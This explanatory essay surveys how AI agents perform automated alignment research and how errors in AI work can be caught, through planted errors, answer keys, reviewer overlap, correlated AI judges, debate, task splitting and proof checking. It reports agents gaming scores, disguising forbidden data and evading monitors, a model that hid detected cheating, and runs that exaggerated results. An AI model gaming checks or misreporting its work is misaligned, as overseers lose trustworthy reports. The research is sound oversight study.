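Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme have tested how well AI agents do alignment research when a score can tell them whether they have succeeded. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that mimics people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model teaches a larger, stronger one, and the aim is for the student to do better than its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

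(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and scored 0.23 on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, so the two groups did not put in equal effort.

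The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt to the test. Results on new data are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. One of the top methods produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. They tested it in only one simple way, so it might still work at that scale.

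The agents found ways to cheat that Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. Agents also worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers knew what the agents were supposed to be doing, so they were able to catch and disqualify such entries. The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking an idea took far less time than inventing it would have. For now, this counts against the worry that AI systems will make arguments people cannot understand.

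The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered the ten measurable alignment failures mentioned earlier, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. The researchers assigned each failure to five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had up to 48 hours to find training methods that would reduce the failure in a small open model, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The agents described each method in writing before they saw its results, and another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.

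For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the scores so that a method earned no credit unless all of them improved. They also kept a benchmark hidden from the agents, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The share was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the unseen benchmark. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also held in almost all of a series of audits in which one AI invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour and grades the response. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over. This fits the arithmetic of the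 ten tests, where a second kind of evidence helped more than further evidence of the same kind.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours to develop each one. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

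The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents' best result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The study is good evidence that agents can search through many possible training methods cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they have better judgement than people.

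Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that were easy to measure with existing public benchmarks. The slow cycle of trying and testing methods was also taking up researchers' time. Chen and colleagues considered the work comparatively safe to automate, and cited Bowkis and colleagues as a reason. A human judge can miss an agent's errors on hard-to-supervise tasks, but here a benchmark score showed whether a fix worked.

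Even in this study, a check seems to have missed some damage to the models' general abilities, because it could detect only large losses. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every method passed because each fall was within the margin of error. Ten falls out of ten would be very unlikely by chance if the cases were independent. They are not fully independent, because several used the same model, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues report the falls and say that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged.

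A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor, also an AI system, caught. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

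A smaller experiment in the same study came closest to the plan of having each generation of models align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution had closed 65% of the safety gap measured by the audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit scores, whereas in the main experiments the researchers used the audits only as a final test. The result shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one on a measure people have chosen, but it is little evidence about behaviour the audits do not cover.

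Some alignment failures have no benchmark. They may be new, or they may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures from problems in earlier generations of models. An overall safety assessment would also have to allow for these failures, including any that neither the researchers nor their agents had thought of.

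## How can unnoticed errors be counted and caught?

Researchers can estimate how many errors a laboratory's reviewers have missed, even though the reviewers themselves can't tell whether 4 remain or 64. The number depends on how good the reviewers are, which researchers can measure. They can plant errors and count how many a checker finds, set problems whose answers they know and the checker doesn't, or compare what two reviewers find in the same work. The resulting estimates are often too low.

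### Planting errors

Suppose the mouse laboratory plants 20 errors in a year's worth of AI analyses and its reviewers catch 18 of them, which suggests that they catch 90% of errors. If they also catch 36 errors that the laboratory didn't plant, the analyses probably contained about 36 / 0.9 = 40 such errors, and about 4 remain undetected.

AI reviewers have often done badly on tests with planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test with 115 scientific papers, each with one error planted in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best AI reviewer, which used a small model trained for reviewing, mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. A reviewer using a general model about fifty times as large mentioned it in 21%. In some of the failures, the reviewer had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. Both reviewers used open models, and the strongest commercial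 systems might do better.

*ReviewerGPT?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 found the error in 7 of 13 short papers, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the study counted a success if any of several answers to any of several prompts mentioned the error. The six papers on which GPT-4 failed did not contain a complete proof, so it would have needed outside knowledge to find the flaw. GPT-4 also sometimes called a correct passage wrong.

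Even simple clerical errors can get past an AI checker. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into a table of facts that people had copied from publications, then asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped with those of other cells, and cited page numbers as evidence.

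The main weakness of the method is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples from a set of 145. In one, the researchers changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the summary but not in the results. In another, they reversed a statement that a model's training and test data did not overlap, although a later section still described the separation. A careful reader can catch both by comparing two parts of the paper. The wrong control group in the mouse report contradicts nothing else in the report, so a reviewer could catch every planted contradiction and still miss it.

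Errors can be much harder to catch when they are close to the truth. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI help to report illegal online content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Their odds of judging correctly were about ten times as high when the AI's mistaken suggestion was out of scope as when it was a near miss. For example, if people were right 30% of the time after near misses, they would be right about 82% of the time after out-of-scope suggestions. The ratio is uncertain and could plausibly be between about 4 and 28.

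A laboratory that plants blatant errors will overrate its reviewers. If they catch 90% of the planted errors but only 36% of the genuine ones, then finding 36 genuine errors means there are 100 in total and they have missed 64. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test for alignment research, in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to help find them. The agent may well think of errors that the organisers would not, but those errors would still be deliberate.

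### Questions with a hidden answer key

Researchers can also study naturally occurring AI errors, as long as the researchers know the right answers and the checkers do not. In the experiment described earlier, for example, people judged a model's programs without seeing the benchmark's tests.

Questions with known answers are harder to find for research that nobody can easily check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. The first is tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else, so the specialist can supply the answer key and non-specialists can do the checking. The second is problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended. More of these would be available for a model with an older cutoff.

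*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest experiment of this kind with human judges. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each question without help, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so they could have corrected a little over a third of its errors. Both were wrong on another 22%.

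Those percentages don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that models often get wrong. They also accepted datasets in which up to a tenth of the answer key might be wrong, so some apparent errors could be correct answers that were marked wrong.

With an answer key, researchers can also measure how well limited checking works. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reviewer with time to check 200 picks a batch that contains 60 of the errors. The reviewer has caught 60% of the errors, and 40 of the 800 unchecked answers, or 5%, are wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves that once the original error rate and the number of reviewed answers are fixed, either of these results determines the other. If a company advertises both a high catch rate and a low remaining error rate, the second figure therefore adds no new evidence.

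### Comparing two reviewers

A laboratory can estimate how many errors it has missed, without planting any or knowing the right answers, by using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

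Now suppose two reviewers separately check the laboratory's analyses. Anna finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, and 18 errors appear on both lists. Ben found 18 of Anna's 30, so his detection rate seems to be 60%. If his 24 errors are 60% of the total, there are 40. The general formula is

estimated total = (errors Anna found × errors Ben found) / errors both found,

which gives 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they found 36 different errors, so about 4 remain.

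Quality inspectors in factories can also use this method. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that it requires three counts: the defects only the first inspector found, those only the second found, and those both found. In this example, the counts are 12, 6 and 18. The reviewers therefore have to keep separate lists, and the laboratory loses the information if they discuss the work before writing anything down.

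The formula assumes that Ben is as likely to find an error that Anna missed as one that she found. Suppose instead that the analyses contain 100 errors, and that neither reviewer could have noticed 60 of them because both learned the same wrong rule about control groups. If Anna finds 75% of the other 40 errors and Ben finds 60% of them, their lists will look the same as before.

| | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot |
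|---|---|---|
| Errors in the analyses | 40 | 100 |
| Errors that neither reviewer could notice | 0 | 60 |
| Anna found | 30 | 30 |
| Ben found | 24 | 24 |
| Both found | 18 | 18 |
| Found by at least one of them | 36 | 36 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 40 |
| Errors still unseen | 4 | 64 |

The laboratory cannot tell from the counts which column it is in. More reviewers with the same training would find only the remaining 4 visible errors. Planted errors might not help either. If the laboratory's own staff choose what to plant, they will choose kinds of error they know about, and both methods could give an estimate of 40 errors when there are actually 100.

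The estimate can also be too high. If Anna mostly checks the statistics and Ben mostly checks the laboratory methods, their lists will overlap very little. With 2 shared errors instead of 18, the formula would give a total of 360.

A reviewer with a different background can test the estimate. If a statistician from another field rechecks the analyses and finds 12 errors that both Anna and Ben missed, the estimate of 4 remaining errors was too low. This is a reasonable answer to the sceptic, because a claim about unseen errors can be tested against what a new kind of check finds. Such a claim is hard to test only where nobody has a new kind of check to try.

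### When AI checks AI

The overlap between reviewers' errors matters most when AI systems review each other's work, since even models from different companies can share blind spots.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% had they picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

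Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who took the same tests would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. That would not make the models any better at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark another's answers without an answer key, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

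Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found similar favouritism. A large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. They also found, in a comparison of 130 models, that the more capable models' mistakes were more alike.

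The newest figures suggest that the problem has not gone away. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two replies, and measured how closely their errors went together on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the judges are always wrong at the same time. Ten judges built on five open models had an average correlation of 0.21. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

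n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

where n is the real number of judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

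Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs of replies and gets 80 wrong, and a second model with the same accuracy judges them again. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 pairs, so the second model would miss about 6 of the first model's 80 errors. If they were both wrong 7.7 times as often, the second model would miss about 49 of the 80, even though it judged 92% of all the pairs correctly.

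Faulty answer keys could account for part of this result. If the key is wrong and all three models are right, they all appear to make the same mistake. This would affect models with so few real errors the most. Hossain and colleagues randomly altered up to a tenth of the answers in the key for the ten weaker judges, and the correlation barely changed. But random changes may not resemble the mistakes in a real key, and the three leading models made fewer errors than those judges.

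Nobody has established why better models share more errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was and found almost the same correlation on their main dataset. They also trained three small models with a common reinforcement learning method, and the training did not increase the overlap in errors. Using a different type of judge doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one of the decision models.

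Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the correlation between them but did not always improve the result. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open ones and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. A weak judge can disagree with a strong one just because the weak judge is wrong. The researchers recommend testing combinations of judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers.

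AI models' errors seem to overlap less with people's errors than with each other's. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Someone who could always tell which to believe when a person and Sonnet disagreed would be right 78% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. None of the automatic rules the researchers tried came close. Even when they chose the best rule for each of 260 set-ups after seeing the results, combining two sources was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better one alone.

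### What people catch once they have seen the AI's answer

The people in that comparison had not seen an AI's answer. Most reviewers of AI work see the AI's answer first, which seems to make them worse at noticing errors in it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's answer and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet gave people up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. In the second, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in many of the answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy rose on questions the models got right, so overall accuracy hardly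 changed. The overall figure alone would not show that people lost more than a third of their correct answers on questions the models got wrong.

This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop. But people also tended to follow the model when its list included the right answer. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the reasons it gave for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive.

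Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is not enough to protect people from them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions, so a small loss of accuracy on those questions could cancel a fairly large gain on the rest. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

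Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were right less often. The gains may have come partly from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will help less as models get better at answering the questions people already know.

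Reviewers can also suspect an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. But they revised their own rating 21% of the time when the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% when it was right.

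Giving several reviewers the same AI critique could also make them less independent. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI wrote a critique of a conference paper and found no fault in its own critique. Four people who rated the paper on the basis of that critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper are very weak evidence, but if a shared critique does make reviewers agree more, comparing their lists of errors would underestimate how many errors the work contains.

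The mouse laboratory could avoid some of this by asking a colleague to choose a control group before reading the AI's report. This would take a few minutes, and a difference between the colleague's choice and the AI's would be hard to overlook. The method works only for decisions that somebody thought to ask about in advance.

### AI critics

A company can have another AI, or a fresh copy of the same one, look for faults in work before a person reads it. A fresh copy has not spent hours on the work and does not have to defend it. AI critics have found real errors in published research, including the missing assumptions in the *Annals of Mathematics* papers described earlier.

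Greenblatt's Redwood Research post reports encouraging but limited results. He combined AI reviewers with checklists and instructions written for his particular task. He estimates this resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another. These are one user's impressions, and he thinks a general-purpose version that did not rely on his judgement would have worked less well. His measures also made the work slower and the results more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too long on it.

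His reviewers did best when he told them what kind of cheating to look for. Without such instructions they often missed it, and even with instructions, a persuasive write-up sometimes misled them. In one case, several agents had worked on the same measurable task, and he asked a model to merge their approaches. One approach had scored well by blatantly cheating. The merging model had identified the cheating but did not clearly report it until he asked, so he wasted time merging and tuning an invalid result.

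More review doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when the system doing the work had already used regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. He suspects that the work had adapted to what reviewers look for, much as a model adapts to the people whose approval it is trained on. He also found that runs in which the AI cheated and exaggerated could achieve less but look better, so the work with the best review could be the worst.

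False alarms are another limit on AI critics. Suppose a critic catches 44% of faulty papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, the same rates as the human experts in *EduPanel*. If 200 of 1,000 papers are faulty, it will flag 88 faulty papers and 80 sound ones, so about half its warnings will be right. If only 50 are faulty, it will flag 22 faulty papers and 95 sound ones, so fewer than one in five warnings will be right. The same critic can therefore become more annoying to use as the work improves, and people who have investigated four false alarms in a row may ignore the fifth warning.

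AI critics could also help correct benchmarks. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, a person can check whether the key is wrong. Sometimes it will be, but strong models share so many errors that their agreement alone doesn't prove it.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. This is meant to give each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the mouse example, the head of the laboratory might never think to question the control group, but the opposing AI could point out that the untreated mice had received no injections, which would leave her only one fact to check.

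Recent experiments with human judges support, to some extent, the idea that AI debate helps people assess claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single AI adviser.

In 140 of the sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge ended up wrong in about half of these. However, the researchers had told the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser would usually be right more often, so the experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of debate over ordinary advice.

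In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while a single adviser produced no improvement. When the researchers combined several people's votes, giving some more weight than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

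These are real improvements, but each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Even the weighted vote was wrong on about a third of the questions, which is too often for a check used to approve a drug trial or a powerful AI system.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. Under one set of conditions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did no better. On panels of copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed on panels of different models.

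Developers can also use debates to train models by rewarding the side that convinces the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026 on this kind of training. Kenton and colleagues found that it produced less reward hacking than a standard method that relies on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. Debate training can therefore teach models to persuade, as training for approval can.

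A debate also exposes only errors that at least one side detects. If both debaters are copies of a model that has no knowledge of injections and appetite, neither will mention the control group. The judge will hear a vigorous argument about something else and may become more confident than before.

### Splitting the task into parts

People who cannot judge a whole report may be able to judge its parts. The laboratory could divide its question about the drug into smaller ones: which mice received injections, which group the AI used for comparison, whether that group matched the treated mice in everything but the drug, and whether the arithmetic was right. A student could answer most of these and would easily see that the control group was wrong.

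Choosing the questions is a large part of the checking, though. If the AI that wrote the report also divides it up, it may leave out the question about matching the groups for the same reason that it chose the wrong group. Some parts will also remain difficult, and Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the safety of a different system. They think that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

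In Shi and colleagues' experiment, splitting questions into parts raised people's overall accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, and reduced the share of Gemini's errors that they corrected. The method was supposed to give people the parts that Gemini was unsure about. But on the questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself because its repeated answers agreed with one another, so people mostly reviewed answers instead of supplying their own. If an AI makes the same mistake every time, a method like this will classify its answer as confident and may not give people the parts that most need their attention.

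The answers then have to be combined. For a proof this is simple, because the conclusion follows if every step is valid. A safety assessment, though, combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may all depend on one assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of debate and task splitting do not handle this well.

### Machine-checked proof

A program such as Lean can check a mathematical proof without understanding what it is about. Somebody first writes the theorem and the proof in a precise language. The program then tests whether each step follows from earlier steps, the definitions and a short list of accepted axioms. A step that does not follow will fail, however persuasive the author is and whether the author is a person or an AI. The part of the program that decides whether to accept a proof is small enough for experts to examine closely.

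No other remedy removes a whole class of errors as completely as proof checking, which is already used on a large scale, as in OpenAI's October 2026 collection. A good proof checker also catches errors that no reviewer has thought of, which neither an AI critic nor a checklist can be relied on to do.

A proof checker cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant. Suppose a company wants to prove that its software sorts a list of numbers correctly, and writes the requirement as "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it." A program that deletes every number and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. This kind of omission is easy to see in one sentence but much harder in several pages of definitions.

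Careful people also make this kind of mistake, as the translators in the *Annals* project did. An AI rewarded for proofs that pass could also learn to choose versions of a theorem that are easier to prove. So people still have to compare the formal statement with the original, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

For most hard-to-verify work, there is no theorem whose proof would show that the work is right. A machine-checked proof could show that the mouse report's significance test was correct, but the test was never in doubt. To prove that the report made the right comparison, someone would have to define what makes a control group suitable and record how the laboratory treated each mouse.

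### Training on checkable tasks

All the remedies described so far look for errors after the AI has made them. Developers would need fewer checks if they could train a model on problems with known answers and be sure that it would work just as carefully on problems without them.

Anthropic's automated researchers worked on the problem of using a weak model to teach a stronger one. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The weak teachers were right 79.2% of the time on average. Their students started at 75.1% and reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' answers, including the mistakes. Students trained on the correct answers reached 86.3%. By the formula used for the automated researchers, the students of weak teachers closed about 46% of the gap between their teachers' accuracy and that of students trained on correct answers.

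The students gained most when their mistakes differed from their teacher's. Some of the improvement came from knowledge the students already had and learned to use, and some from knowledge only the teacher had. If models' mistakes continue to become more similar as the models become more capable, models will have less to learn from each other and will be able to catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

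These results suggest that imperfect supervision can produce better work than the supervisor could do. But the researchers could measure the improvement only because they had the correct answers, which developers lack when work is hard to check.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this. Researchers could develop a theory that reliably predicts when skills carry over, or improve their methods of judging the hard work directly. The second option leads back to debate and task splitting, with their limits. For now, the best available test may be to train models in several ways and compare them on finished research they have not seen. This would show which kind of training carries over best to problems people have solved, but developers would still have to assume that it also works on unsolved ones.
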